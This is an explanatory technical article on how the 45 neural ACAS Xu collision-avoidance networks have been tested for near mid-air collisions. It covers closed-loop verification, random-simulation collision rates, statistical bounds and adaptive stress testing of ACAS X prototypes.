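# What simulation search and closed-loop reachability found on the neural ACAS Xu networks

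## The ACAS Xu networks and what it means to test them

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It belongs to the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) family, which the US Federal Aviation Administration began to support at the start of the 2010s as a successor to TCAS, the system that large airliners carry today. Both are a last safeguard, needed mostly in the final minute before an impact, when flight planning and air traffic control have failed to keep aircraft apart. The aircraft that carries the system is called the ownship, and the aircraft it must avoid is called the intruder.

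The early ACAS Xu prototype looked up its manoeuvres in a very large table. Researchers at Stanford, Johns Hopkins and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory found that small neural networks could replace the table, and a public set of 45 such networks has since become a common test case in neural network verification, where researchers try to prove mathematically what a network can and cannot output. Most of these studies examine the networks by themselves. Fewer examine whether an aircraft steered by the networks can collide with another. Some of these use simulation search, which runs many encounters to find one that ends in a collision. Others use reachability analysis, which computes sets of states to try to prove that no encounter in a given set can end in one.

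### From a table to 45 networks

An airliner avoids a collision by climbing or descending. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that many unmanned aircraft climb and descend too slowly for this to be enough, so ACAS Xu also issues horizontal advisories. The five horizontal advisories are clear of conflict, weak left and weak right (turns of 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second). The neural networks compress only this horizontal logic.

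ACAS Xu's designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible next states with assigned probabilities and each outcome carries a reward or penalty. The penalty is large for a collision and small for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. Dynamic programming works backward from the moment of collision to calculate the expected total of rewards and penalties for each pair of state and advisory. In flight, the system picks the advisory with the best expected total for the current state.

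Seven variables describe the state:

- the distance to the intruder (ρ)
- the angle to the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading (θ)
- the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's (ψ)
- the ownship's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (τ)
- the previous advisory

Because the table is a grid over seven variables, the full version took up hundreds of gigabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that dropping grid points where the values change smoothly shrank it by a factor of 180, to 120 million states with five values each. That still takes up over 2 GB. Any modern computer can hold it, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, so the designers wanted something that would run on the hardware already flying. They considered a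 size under 120 MB workable.

In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016), Julian, Lopez and colleagues reduced the memory much further by training a single network, with seven inputs and about 600,000 parameters, to imitate the table. The network needs 2.4 MB, a thousandth of the original. (The 5 MB figure also cited is the size of the weights saved as a text file.) In many states the two best advisories have nearly equal scores, so a network can reproduce the scores closely and still get the order wrong. With an ordinary squared-error loss, the network matched the table's turn advisories only 72 to 74 percent of the time. An asymmetric loss, which penalizes errors more when they could change the order, raised that to between 90 and 94 percent. Over all grid states, the network and the table still disagreed about the best advisory roughly 2 percent of the time,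 so a fault in a compressed network need not be a fault in the table.

The large network took about 50 times as long as a table lookup. This was a practical problem because the system must produce an advisory every second, which can require hundreds of network evaluations with up to 30 intruders nearby. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen therefore split the training data into 45 parts, one for each combination of previous advisory and τ, and trained a small network on each. Only one small network runs per evaluation, so the run time fell to slightly below that of the table.

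*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the version that later studies have tested. Each of the 45 networks has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 units and five outputs. The units are ReLUs, which pass a positive number through unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Each network has roughly 13,300 weights and biases, or about 600,000 in all, so the split into 45 networks needed no extra memory.

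### One second of an encounter

In flight, the previous advisory and τ select the network. There are five possible previous advisories and nine values of τ (0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds). If the last advisory was weak left and the aircraft will lose vertical separation in 5 seconds, the system runs network N(2,3), because weak left is the second advisory and 5 is the third value of τ. The network receives the distance, the two angles and the two speeds, and returns five scores, one for each advisory. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score, and the ownship flies it for one second. The system then repeats the process with the new geometry, possibly using a different network, because the advisory just issued is now the previous one. Using the last advisory to select the network keeps the system from switching rapidly between left and right near a decision boundary.

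In an in-plane encounter, both aircraft stay at the same altitude, so τ remains at zero and only five of the 45 networks run. In an out-of-plane encounter, the aircraft start at different altitudes and τ counts down.

To test the networks one also needs a model of how aircraft move. The basic one, which Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out, treats each aircraft as a point with constant speed v and heading φ:

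x′ = v cos φ, y′ = v sin φ, φ′ = u

Here u is the turn rate, which is 0, 1.5 or 3 degrees per second to either side for the ownship and always 0 for the intruder, which flies straight. Sensors are perfect, and the ownship obeys each advisory exactly and at once. The model treats "clear of conflict" as "do not turn", although on a real aircraft it would leave the operator free to manoeuvre. Bak and Tran chose these assumptions because they make the controller's task easier, so a failure can't be blamed on sensor error or an unpredictable intruder. At 1,200 ft/s, a strong turn (3 degrees per second) has a radius of almost 23,000 ft.

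The operating range comes from the training data. The distance runs from 0 to 60,760 ft (ten nautical miles), the ownship's speed from 100 to 1,200 ft/s, and the intruder's speed from 0 to 1,200 ft/s. The two angles can take any value. Beyond 60,760 ft, the advisory is always "clear of conflict". Bak and Tran start every encounter outside that distance so that the networks can act throughout the approach.

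A near mid-air collision (NMAC), the event to avoid, occurs when two aircraft are less than 500 ft apart horizontally and less than 100 ft apart vertically at the same time. With this definition, testers don't need to model the aircraft's wings and fuselages. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one NMAC in ten is an actual collision, though the literature on these networks often calls NMACs "collisions". The networks receive altitude information only through τ, so Bak and Tran count a state as an NMAC when the horizontal distance is below 500 ft and τ is zero.

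### Why one correct network call is not enough

Most proofs about the 45 networks are open-loop, meaning they cover the scores a network computes in a single call but not how the aircraft then moves. *Reluplex* introduced ten open-loop properties and an algorithm that searches for an input violating a given property. If the search ends without finding one, the property holds for every input in the stated region, including those never tested.

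The third property, φ3, requires that clear of conflict never get the best score when the intruder is straight ahead and flying toward the ownship. It applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 ft away and within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of the ownship's nose, its relative heading is at least 3.10 radians (almost exactly opposite), the ownship flies at 980 ft/s or more, and the intruder flies at 960 ft/s or more. The algorithm proved φ3 for all 42 networks it was meant for, which exclude the three for a previous advisory of clear of conflict and a τ of 60 seconds or more.

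In the states that φ3 covers, the two aircraft close at a speed of at least about 1,940 ft/s, so the distance between them falls below 500 ft within 0.7 seconds, before the next advisory is due. In that time, a strong turn shifts the ownship sideways by only about 12 ft. At equal altitude, every state that φ3 covers therefore leads to an NMAC, even though φ3 holds in all of them. A turn half a minute earlier could have helped, but φ3 doesn't require one. It also doesn't constrain the direction of the turn, so a controller that alternated between strong left and strong right every second would satisfy φ3 while flying nearly straight.

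A failed open-loop property is just as hard to interpret. The second of the ten properties says that clear of conflict never gets the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower than the ownship. It was false for 35 networks, but the researchers judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is distant. Whether this bias ever causes a collision depends on what happens over the following seconds.

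Safety therefore has to be analysed in a closed loop, with the controller and the aircraft running together, because each advisory changes the state that the controller receives next. This makes the analysis much harder. Two aircraft closing head-on at the maximum combined speed of 2,400 ft/s cross the operating range in about 25 seconds. Even that short encounter involves 25 network calls with five possible outcomes each, or about 3 × 10¹⁷ possible sequences of advisories, and slower encounters last for minutes. In *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues identify switching between networks as the largest challenge, because an analysis that cannot determine the current advisory has to follow several networks in the next step.

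### Four verdicts

A closed-loop test of the 45 networks can end in four ways.

A confirmed collision is an encounter with specific positions, headings and speeds that ends in an NMAC when simulated with the original networks. One is enough to refute the claim that the controller is safe over any set of encounters that includes it, under the same model of motion. It does not show how often such encounters occur in real airspace, and the networks are not always at fault. No controller can guarantee an escape from a faster intruder that deliberately steers toward the ownship, so the straight-flying intruder of the basic model is a more informative test of the networks.

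"No collision found" means that a simulation search found none. If the encounters were independent random draws, then after 1.5 million draws without an NMAC, the chance of an NMAC per draw is below about two in a million, with 95 percent confidence. That bound applies only to the distribution the encounters were drawn from, and there could still be a small region of state space in which every encounter ends in an NMAC. A guided search, which steers toward likely failures, does not support this bound without further correction, though a good guided search that finds no NMAC gives some reassurance.

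A set of encounters is certified safe when a proof rules out an NMAC for every encounter in it. Reachability tools typically compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every state the aircraft can reach and possibly some that they cannot. If this set stays clear of the NMAC region, so does every real trajectory. Simulations cannot give this guarantee, however many are run. But the proof holds only for the starting set, motion model and exact controller it assumes. Bak and Tran check for NMACs only at one-second intervals, and at 2,400 ft/s an intruder can cross the 1,000 ft wide danger zone in less than half a second, between two checks. Their proofs also apply to a quantized system, in which the inputs are rounded to a grid before the networks run, and they warn that its safety does not carry over to the original networks. Rounding errors in the verification software can also invalidate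 a proof. *Reluplex* used floating-point arithmetic and did not claim full soundness.

The remaining verdict, "possibly unsafe", means that the over-approximation touches the NMAC region. A collision may really be reachable, or the computed set may be too loose. Analysts usually try to settle this by splitting the starting set into smaller pieces and repeating the analysis, or by simulating from a suspicious starting point. Until then, a "possibly unsafe" region may be entirely safe or may contain a collision, and counting such regions does not give a collision rate.

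### Systems that share the name

All of this depends on knowing which controller was tested, and the label "ACAS Xu" could refer to at least five. Sheikhi and Bak (2023) state in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* that they will call the neural compression simply "the ACAS Xu system", which is convenient within the paper but misleading when its results are quoted elsewhere.

| Controller | What selects the advisory | How to recognise it |
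|---|---|---|
| Table-based ACAS X prototypes | A lookup table | No neural network; the ACAS Xu horizontal table has 120 million states, while the ACAS Xa tables for crewed aircraft give vertical advisories |
| First compression (2016) | One large network | Seven inputs, including τ and the previous advisory |
| Network array of the 2018 compression paper | 45 networks, 45 units per layer | The highest score wins; further costs modify the scores afterwards |
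| The 45 networks | 45 networks, 50 units per layer | The lowest score wins; both speeds are inputs |
| HorizontalCAS | Fewer networks, with half as many units per layer | Distances below 50,000 ft; speeds fixed at 200 ft/s (ownship) and 185 ft/s (intruder) |

HorizontalCAS, an open-source system modelled on early ACAS Xu, is the easiest to confuse with ACAS Xu because its advisories look the same and its name suggests a component of that system. A proof about HorizontalCAS covers one pair of speeds and a different set of networks, so it neither contradicts nor confirms a collision found with the 45 ACAS Xu networks.

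The 2018 array is more similar to the 45 networks, and the differences are mostly outside the networks themselves. The complete logic that Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen simulated adds a penalty to the clear-of-conflict advisory if an alert is under way and the aircraft would pass within 4,000 ft of each other on their present courses. Other penalties, added in flight, discourage the system from ending a strong turn too early. The closed-loop studies by Bak and Tran and by Sheikhi and Bak omit these corrections and select the advisory with the lowest raw score, so the collisions they report are for the networks alone. None of the four verdicts on the 45 networks can show whether the full prototype, with its table, its corrections and its vertical advisories, would have had the same collisions.

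## Looking for collisions with random simulation

The simplest closed-loop test is to simulate random encounters and count the near mid-air collisions (NMACs). If k of N encounters end in an NMAC, the estimated probability is k/N, with a relative error of about 1/√k. Finding 100 NMACs therefore gives a relative error of about 10 percent, whether it takes ten thousand runs or ten million. The rarer NMACs are, the more runs it takes to find enough of them. Katz and colleagues note that if the true probability is 10⁻⁹, testers have to simulate billions of encounters.

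A tester must choose how often the intruder will be fast, slow, head-on or overtaking before drawing any samples. The result k/N is a probability under that distribution only.

The developers of the compressed networks used an encounter model, a statistical model of how aircraft behave near each other. The encounter models that preceded ACAS X came from nine months of radar tracks over much of the continental United States. One part of a typical model draws the starting state and preserves dependencies in the data, such as the tendency of higher aircraft to fly faster. Another part moves the aircraft forward step by step, so they turn, climb and change speed much as real aircraft do. Sheikhi and Bak instead drew each variable uniformly from its permitted range. Under uniform sampling, an ownship speed of 1,150 ft/s, which is faster than sound at sea level, comes up as often as 300 ft/s.

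### The developers' encounters

In 2016, Julian and colleagues compared the single large network with the lookup table on just over 1.5 million encounters from an airspace encounter model, with simulated sensor noise. They weighted each encounter by its relative probability.

This study predates the 45-network design, though it is often cited as a test of "the ACAS Xu networks". Julian and colleagues tested that design in 2018 on 10 million encounters. By then they had also changed the lookup table, because the old one often interrupted an alert with a premature clear-of-conflict advisory. The two halves of the table below are therefore not comparable.

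| Controller | Encounters | NMAC probability | Alert | Reversal of turn direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 1.5 million | 1.546 × 10⁻⁴ | 55.5% | 0.74% |
| One large network | 1.5 million | 1.272 × 10⁻⁴ | 53.1% | 0.69% |
| Updated table | 10 million | 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ | 67.1% | 2.70% |
| 45-network array, first version | 10 million | 1.846 × 10⁻⁴ | 56.7% | 4.75% |
| Array, clear-of-conflict penalty moved out of training | 10 million | 1.564 × 10⁻⁴ | 61.0% | 4.35% |
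| Array, also trained with in-flight penalties | 10 million | 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ | 65.1% | 3.14% |

The large network had 18 percent fewer NMACs than the table it was trained to imitate, and it alerted slightly less often. Julian and colleagues attribute this to how each one interpolates between grid points. The table uses the values of the nearest point, which gives its alerting regions ragged edges, while the network's output varies smoothly. In one encounter from the 2018 paper, the network alerted seven seconds before the table, and the aircraft missed each other.

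Neither paper gives error bars, so the effect of chance can only be estimated roughly. If all encounters had equal weight, the 2016 probabilities would correspond to about 232 NMACs for the table and 191 for the network. With independent samples, that gap of 41 would be about two standard errors. In the 2018 test, the final array's advantage over the updated table is about 21 NMACs out of nearly 1,500, well within the noise of independent samples. The comparison is more precise than independent samples would allow because both controllers ran on the same encounters, though unequal weights reduce its precision. It is safer to treat the final array as equal to the table than as better. The first array's disadvantage, about 370 extra NMACs, is too large to dismiss in the same way.

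After that first result, the developers re-examined the training data. The table penalizes giving clear of conflict too early, but only in a sharply bounded band of states. Far from the intruder, the clear-of-conflict score is about zero outside the band and −15 or lower inside it. A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so it reproduces this jump poorly, and trying to fit it also made the network's scores worse elsewhere. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and added it to the network's output instead. They then found that the asymmetric loss had widened the gap between the best and second-best scores so much that the penalties applied in flight could no longer change the advisory as intended. Training the networks to match the table's choices after those penalties lowered the NMAC probability to the table's level.

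An NMAC probability of 1.272 × 10⁻⁴ means about one NMAC in 7,900 simulated encounters. Converting this to a rate per flight hour would also require knowing how often aircraft meet in this way. Julian and colleagues describe their encounters as representative of the airspace but focused on near misses. They caution that the reduction in alerts might disappear in a broader sample. Bak and Tran add that the sensor noise and the manoeuvring make the cause of each NMAC unclear.

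### Collisions that the risk ratio hides

The standard safety measure for a collision-avoidance system is the risk ratio, the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it. A ratio below 1 means the system reduces risk overall. For TCAS, Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that equipping one of the two aircraft cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 (a risk ratio of about 0.125). Equipping both cuts it by a factor of about 62.

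The risk ratio compares two totals, so it can't distinguish collisions that the system failed to prevent from collisions that it caused. Suppose 1,000 of a million encounters end in an NMAC when no system is running. System A prevents 875 of these and causes none, leaving 125. System B prevents 975 but causes 100 new ones, also leaving 125. Both have a risk ratio of 0.125, but four-fifths of the NMACs under system B would not have happened without it.

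The 45 networks do cause collisions of this kind. In one encounter that Bak and Tran found, the intruder approaches from behind while the ownship is already moving away from the intruder's straight path. The networks command a turn back into that path, and the two aircraft collide. Bak and Tran use the case to warn that a system can do well on the with-and-without comparison and still create collisions in specific situations.

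A tester can expose such cases by simulating every encounter with and without the system and counting the two kinds of NMAC separately. The developers' comparison of networks with tables has a similar gap. Their papers illustrate encounters in which the network avoids an NMAC that the table does not, but the published totals show only the net difference, not how many encounters went the other way.

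### Eight tests with uniform sampling

Sheikhi and Bak tested the 45 networks without sensor noise or airspace data. The ownship starts at the origin, and the intruder starts 60,760 to 63,160 ft away and flies straight. Their eight tests, T1 to T8, each hold different variables fixed and draw the rest at random. For each test they ran a million in-plane simulations and a million out-of-plane ones with τ starting above 25 seconds.

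| Test | Drawn at random | Held fixed | Collisions, in-plane | Collisions, out-of-plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Intruder position | Intruder 1,019 ft/s, ownship 111 ft/s, heading 3.93 rad | 0.2333% | 0 |
| T2 | Both speeds | Distance 62,053 ft, heading 1.11 rad | 0.5963% | 0 |
| T3 | Intruder heading | Distance 62,137 ft, intruder 695 ft/s, ownship 109 ft/s | 0.2258% | 0 |
| T4 | Intruder position and heading | Intruder 1,194 ft/s, ownship 133 ft/s | 0.0687% | 0.0003% |
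| T5 | Intruder position and speed | Ownship 113 ft/s, heading 4.29 rad | 0.0258% | 0.0005% |
| T6 | Both speeds, intruder heading | Distance 62,559 ft | 0.0022% | 0 |
| T7 | Intruder position, both speeds | Heading 4.98 rad | 0.0004% | 0 |
| T8 | Intruder position and heading, both speeds | None | 0.0008% | 0 |

The column heading in the original table gives the rates in percent, but the caption calls them collisions per million simulations. The rates must be percentages, because a million simulations can produce 8 collisions (0.0008 percent) but not 0.0008 of a collision. Bak and Tran ran many more simulations with similar sampling and found about 11 in-plane collisions per million, which also supports reading the rates as percentages. Taking the caption literally would understate every rate by a factor of 10,000.

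Random simulation found confirmed collisions in all eight in-plane tests. T7 and T8 had 4 and 8 collisions in a million runs, while T2 had about one in every 170 runs. Sheikhi and Bak call all of the proposed properties difficult to falsify with random simulation, which is a fair description of T7 and T8 but not of T2.

T2's rate is about 750 times T8's, although both tests use the same networks and motion model. The difference comes from the fixed values, and Sheikhi and Bak's paper does not explain how they chose them. Four tests fix the ownship's speed at values between 109 and 133 ft/s, in the bottom 3 percent of the permitted range. If those four speeds had been drawn independently and uniformly, the chance of all four being that low would be less than one in a million. Bak and Tran had found many of their collisions with slow ownships, so the fixed values may well come from encounters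 already known to end in collision.

Geometry supports this suspicion. An intruder that starts about 62,000 ft away passes within 500 ft of an ownship that never turns only if its motion relative to the ownship points within about half a degree of it. For a randomly placed intruder, that happens about 0.26 percent of the time. T1's collision rate is 0.23 percent, so the networks seem to have prevented few collisions there. The same calculation for T3, where only the heading varies, gives between 0.22 and 0.30 percent without any avoidance, and the measured rate was 0.23 percent.

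In T8, by contrast, geometry alone would produce roughly 2,000 to 2,600 collisions per million runs. The lower figure applies if the simulation checks for an NMAC only once a second. With the networks there were 8. Sheikhi and Bak report no runs without the networks, so the baseline is an estimate, but it implies a risk ratio below 0.01 for T8. The networks therefore prevent more than 99 percent of collisions when all the variables are random, but almost none in T1 and T3. A collision rate such as 0.2 percent can't be interpreted without knowing which test produced it.

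The developers' NMAC probability for the large network is about 16 times T8's rate, but that doesn't make T8's the better result. The developers concentrated on near misses, added sensor noise and let aircraft manoeuvre, while most of T8's encounters would have ended safely with no system at all. The controllers also differ, because Sheikhi and Bak leave out the developers' score penalties.

### Intruders that turn

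Sheikhi and Bak repeated the in-plane tests with an intruder that turns at a constant rate for the whole encounter. In T8, the collision rate rose from 0.0008 percent to 0.041 percent for a strong left turn, 0.045 percent for a strong right turn, 0.058 percent for a weak left turn and 0.060 percent for a weak right turn. That is about 410 to 600 collisions per million runs instead of 8, or 50 to 75 times as many.

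The intruder in these runs flies in a circle regardless of where the ownship is, completing a lap in two minutes in a strong turn and four minutes in a weak one. One plausible reason for the increase is how ACAS X's designers modelled intruders. Katz and colleagues explain that the model behind the tables gives the intruder random accelerations that average zero, so a turn sustained for minutes is very unlikely under that model. An advisory that works well against a nearly straight path can fail if the intruder keeps curving toward the place where the ownship is going.

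Part of the increase could also be unrelated to the networks, because a circling intruder may cross the ownship's path several times, while one flying straight passes only once. Sheikhi and Bak do not report runs with turning intruders and no collision avoidance, which would be needed to separate the two effects. A strong turn also limits how far the intruder can travel from its starting point. Even at 1,200 ft/s, it never gets more than about 46,000 ft away, so it cannot reach an ownship 60,760 ft away unless the ownship flies toward it. This may be why strong turns produced fewer collisions than weak ones in T8.

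When most variables are fixed, an intruder's turn can either raise or lower the collision rate. In T1, a weak left turn raised it from 0.23 to 1.06 percent, while a weak right turn eliminated collisions. In T2, weak turns in either direction lowered the rate by more than half. T7's published rate for a strong right turn, 0.00009 percent, looks like a misprint. It would equal 0.9 of a collision in a million runs, and the rates for the other three turns in T7 are between 0.076 and 0.094 percent.

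### What zero collisions in a million runs can show

The out-of-plane version of T8 found no collisions in a million runs. To see what this implies, let p be the true probability of a collision per run. The chance that N independent runs all end safely is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N

For N = 1,000,000, the bound is three collisions per million runs, or 0.0003 percent. If the true probability were higher than that, a million runs would include at least one collision more than 95 percent of the time. The bound is inversely proportional to the number of runs, so showing that p is below one in a billion would take three billion runs without a collision.

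The bound holds for the distribution behind T8, in which the intruder is placed at random 60,760 to 63,160 ft away, speeds and headings are drawn uniformly, the initial τ is above 25 seconds, sensors are perfect and the intruder flies straight. It doesn't cover turning intruders or encounters in real airspace, where speeds and headings are distributed differently.

It also does not rule out a sizeable group of dangerous encounters. Six quantities vary in this test: distance, bearing, heading, the two speeds and τ. If the draws are uniform, a block that covers one-tenth of the range of each, including 36 degrees of bearing, 36 degrees of heading and 110 ft/s of ownship speed, contains one-millionth of all encounters. Even if every encounter in it ended in a collision, a million random runs would have a 37 percent chance of missing the block.

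The true collision probability in T8 is above zero. The out-of-plane runs of T4 and T5 produced three and five collisions, respectively, all in encounters within T8's ranges. Bak and Tran used similar sampling in 150 million out-of-plane runs and found an average of 0.07 collisions per 1.5 million runs, or about one in 21 million. At that rate, roughly 19 out of 20 tests of a million runs would find no collision.

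## Guiding the search with adaptive stress testing and fuzzing

A guided search uses the result of each simulated encounter to choose the next one. Random sampling chooses each encounter independently, so if one ends with the aircraft 600 ft apart, just short of an NMAC, the next is no more likely to be similar.

Researchers have tried two guided search methods on collision-avoidance systems. Adaptive stress testing (AST) varies what happens during an encounter, such as when a pilot turns or climbs, to find the most likely way to reach an NMAC. Fuzzing, a technique from software testing, makes small random changes to inputs that have already given interesting results. The fuzzing studies tested the 45 networks, while the published AST studies of ACAS X tested controllers that were not neural networks.

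### How AST scores an encounter

AST treats the simulation as a Markov decision process, the framework that ACAS Xu's designers used to choose advisories that keep the aircraft apart. In AST, the collision-avoidance system is part of the environment, and the algorithm chooses disturbances that bring the aircraft together. A disturbance is anything in the simulation that would otherwise be random, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a pilot's decision to turn. Each disturbance x has a known probability p(x | s) in the current state s.

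The goal, as Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, define it, is the sequence of disturbances that maximizes

p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₙ | sₙ)

among all sequences that end in an NMAC. They turn this goal into a reward for each step:

- R_E, a constant of zero or more, if the encounter ends in an NMAC
- −d if the encounter ends without one, where d is the closest distance between the aircraft
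- log p(x | s) for every step before the end

Reinforcement learning maximizes a sum of rewards, and a sum of log-probabilities is the logarithm of the product above.

In a made-up example, an encounter lasts four seconds and R_E = 0. In each second, the intruder flies straight with probability 0.90, turns gently with probability 0.09 or turns sharply with probability 0.01. The table gives four possible sequences, and the intruder flies straight in any second not listed.

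| Intruder's manoeuvres | Probability | Sum of logs | Closest distance | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.656 | −0.42 | 3,000 ft | −3,000.42 |
| One gentle turn | 0.0656 | −2.72 | 800 ft | −802.72 |
| Three gentle turns | 0.000656 | −7.33 | NMAC | −7.33 |
| Two sharp turns | 0.000081 | −9.42 | NMAC | −9.42 |

Three gentle turns get the highest total, because that NMAC is about eight times as likely as the one with two sharp turns. The distance term matters earlier in the search. One gentle turn doesn't cause an NMAC, but it scores far better than flying straight, which steers the search toward more turning. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) treats the distance term as optional and relies on a large fixed penalty for ending without a failure. That preserves the ranking of failures but doesn't guide the search to the first one. The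 gap between R_E and the penalty also has to be large enough. With R_E = 0, a miss by 600 ft could outscore an NMAC whose log-probabilities add up to −700.

Koren and colleagues point out that the most likely failure puts an upper limit on the likelihood of every other failure. They also warn that the limit doesn't hold if the search settles on a local optimum. The limit also applies only to individual paths. A million different paths, each with a probability of one in a billion, have a combined probability of one in a thousand, so AST does not give an overall NMAC rate.

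In the aircraft simulations, the disturbances vary continuously, so p is a probability density. The NMACs that Lee and colleagues illustrate have densities between about 10⁻¹⁹ and 10⁻⁴. These densities help rank encounters within the model, but they aren't comparable to the NMAC probabilities from random simulation.

### Searching through random seeds

Lee and colleagues received the ACAS X prototype from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as a compiled program. They couldn't read or reset its internal memory, so they couldn't save the state of an encounter and return to it later. Instead, they controlled the simulator's random seeds. A seed is a set of integers that determines what a random number generator will produce, so the same seed always gives the same disturbance. To return to an earlier point in an encounter, the search restarts the simulation and replays the seeds that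 led there.

The search algorithm is Monte Carlo tree search, in which each branch of the tree stands for the seed of one second. Each iteration simulates one full encounter:

1. From the start, the algorithm follows the branch with the highest value of Q + c√(log N / n). Q is the branch's average score so far, N is the number of visits to the current node, and n is the number of times the search has taken this branch. The second term favours branches it has rarely tried.
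2. At each node, it adds a new random seed if the node has fewer than kNᵅ branches.
3. When it reaches a point that is not yet in the tree, it adds that point and finishes the encounter with random seeds.
4. It updates the average score of every branch it used and saves the path if it is the best so far.

Lee and colleagues set c = 100, k = 0.5 and α = 0.85. With these values, after 2,000 iterations the search has tried about 320 disturbances for the first second, each an average of six times.

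The search works with any simulator whose seed can be controlled, regardless of the simulator's internals. It can keep a promising opening and vary what follows. However, neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so the search can't take a turn that nearly worked and make it slightly tighter.

### NMACs in the ACAS X prototypes

The prototypes were versions of ACAS Xa, the table-based variant for crewed aircraft, which tells pilots to climb, descend or level off. In the simulations, every aircraft carried the system and exchanged messages with the others so that two of them wouldn't both climb. Sensors had no noise. Pilots obeyed each advisory exactly, starting five seconds after the first advisory and three seconds after later ones. AST controlled the pilots' climbs and descents when no advisory applied, and their turns and speed changes throughout the encounter.

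Lee and colleagues drew 100 two-aircraft starting states from an encounter model based on radar data and held each one fixed during its search. AST found an NMAC from 18 of them. For the other 82, they could not tell whether an NMAC was impossible or the search had missed it. The 18 percent is not a collision rate, because the starting states were likely to lead to an NMAC and AST then picked the pilots' manoeuvres to cause one.

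In several of the 18 NMACs, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting. In one case, the system told the first aircraft to climb. By the time its pilot responded, it had passed below the other aircraft, so the climb brought the two back together. The system reversed the advisory, but the delay before the next response left too little time, and an NMAC followed 36 seconds into the encounter. Other NMACs involved unusually fast turns, or a pilot who suddenly climbed or dived toward the other aircraft as they were about to pass. In another group, the pilot manoeuvred against the advisory during the delay before complying. ACAS X usually resolved such encounters unless the manoeuvre was very aggressive.

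Lee and colleagues judge these events extremely rare in operation. Their simulator also leaves out the traffic alerts that would warn a pilot before the first advisory, which probably makes such blunders more common in the model than in real flight. Most of these mechanisms are absent from the basic model for the 45 networks, where advisories are horizontal and the ownship obeys at once.

Lee and colleagues also tested three aircraft, placed at equal angles on a circle and heading for the centre, where they would meet after about 40 seconds without intervention. AST found an NMAC from 25 of 100 starting states, with half as many iterations per search. In some of these, the system instructed all three aircraft to follow the same climb rate, so they converged without gaining vertical separation. The system coordinates aircraft in pairs, and each aircraft had received conflicting messages from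 the other two. Usually only one aircraft receives conflicting messages, and it stays level while the others pass above and below. The ACAS X developers already knew about this flaw, so finding it was a useful check that AST can detect real design problems as well as reckless pilot behaviour.

Lee and colleagues also gave AST and random sampling equal computing time on 100 two-aircraft encounters. AST found more NMACs as the time increased, up to about 2,500 seconds, while random sampling found none. Both methods used the same fixed starting states, but random simulation finds NMACs when testers vary the starting state as well. Lee and colleagues cite a set of nearly 6 million encounters in which a later prototype had an NMAC probability of 1.744 × 10⁻⁴, or about a thousand NMACs if every encounter had equal weight. AST's advantage in this comparison is that it can find a failure from a particular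 starting state in little computing time.

### Failures that another system avoids

Some encounters are so difficult that any system would fail, so they are of little help in deciding whether to replace an old system with a new one. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, searched for encounters in which ACAS X fails and TCAS, the system it was to replace, succeeds. They ran one simulator for each system, using the same seeds for both. The reward adds R_E for an NMAC under ACAS X and subtracts R_E for one under TCAS. If there is no NMAC, it subtracts the miss distance under ACAS X and adds the miss distance under TCAS. The reward also includes the log-likelihoods of both simulations.

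Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 starting states, using three hours of processor time on each, and kept the ten best paths from each one. Of those 27,000 paths, 28 contained an NMAC, and they came from only 10 starting states. In their 2020 article, they also ran the reverse search, for encounters in which TCAS fails and ACAS X succeeds. It found 39 paths with an NMAC, from 22 starting states. They find it reassuring that TCAS had 39 percent more of these paths. The number of starting states is probably the fairer measure, since paths from the same start can be variations on one encounter, and it favours ACAS X by more than two to one. TCAS uses hand-written rules, so it isn't a neural network either.

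One cause of the ACAS X failures is that it alerts later than TCAS. This avoids many unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to respond when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. In one encounter, two aircraft approached each other with vertical speeds above 70 ft/s. TCAS issued no advisory, and they passed safely. ACAS X advised both to level off, but they couldn't respond in time and crossed in altitude. It then strengthened the advisories in the original directions, which now sent the aircraft toward each other. Since TCAS didn't intervene, its run shows roughly what would have happened without any system, so ACAS X appears to have caused this NMAC. A search could look for such cases directly by using a simulator with no collision avoidance as the baseline.

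The shared seeds produce the same pilot behaviour only until the two systems act differently, after which the simulators can draw different disturbances. Part of TCAS's success in a given encounter may therefore come from pilots who happened to fly differently. The reward also heavily penalised paths in which a pilot accelerates hard against an advisory, because the ACAS X team already knew about that case and wanted to see others, so the 28 paths can't be used to judge how common it is.

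### A learned search for small drones

As an alternative to the random-seed method, Lipkis, Lee and colleagues, in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, replaced tree search with proximal policy optimization, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a neural network to choose the disturbances. They report that this performed significantly better than tree search and that AST was very effective at finding failures across several settings for aircraft dynamics and coordination.

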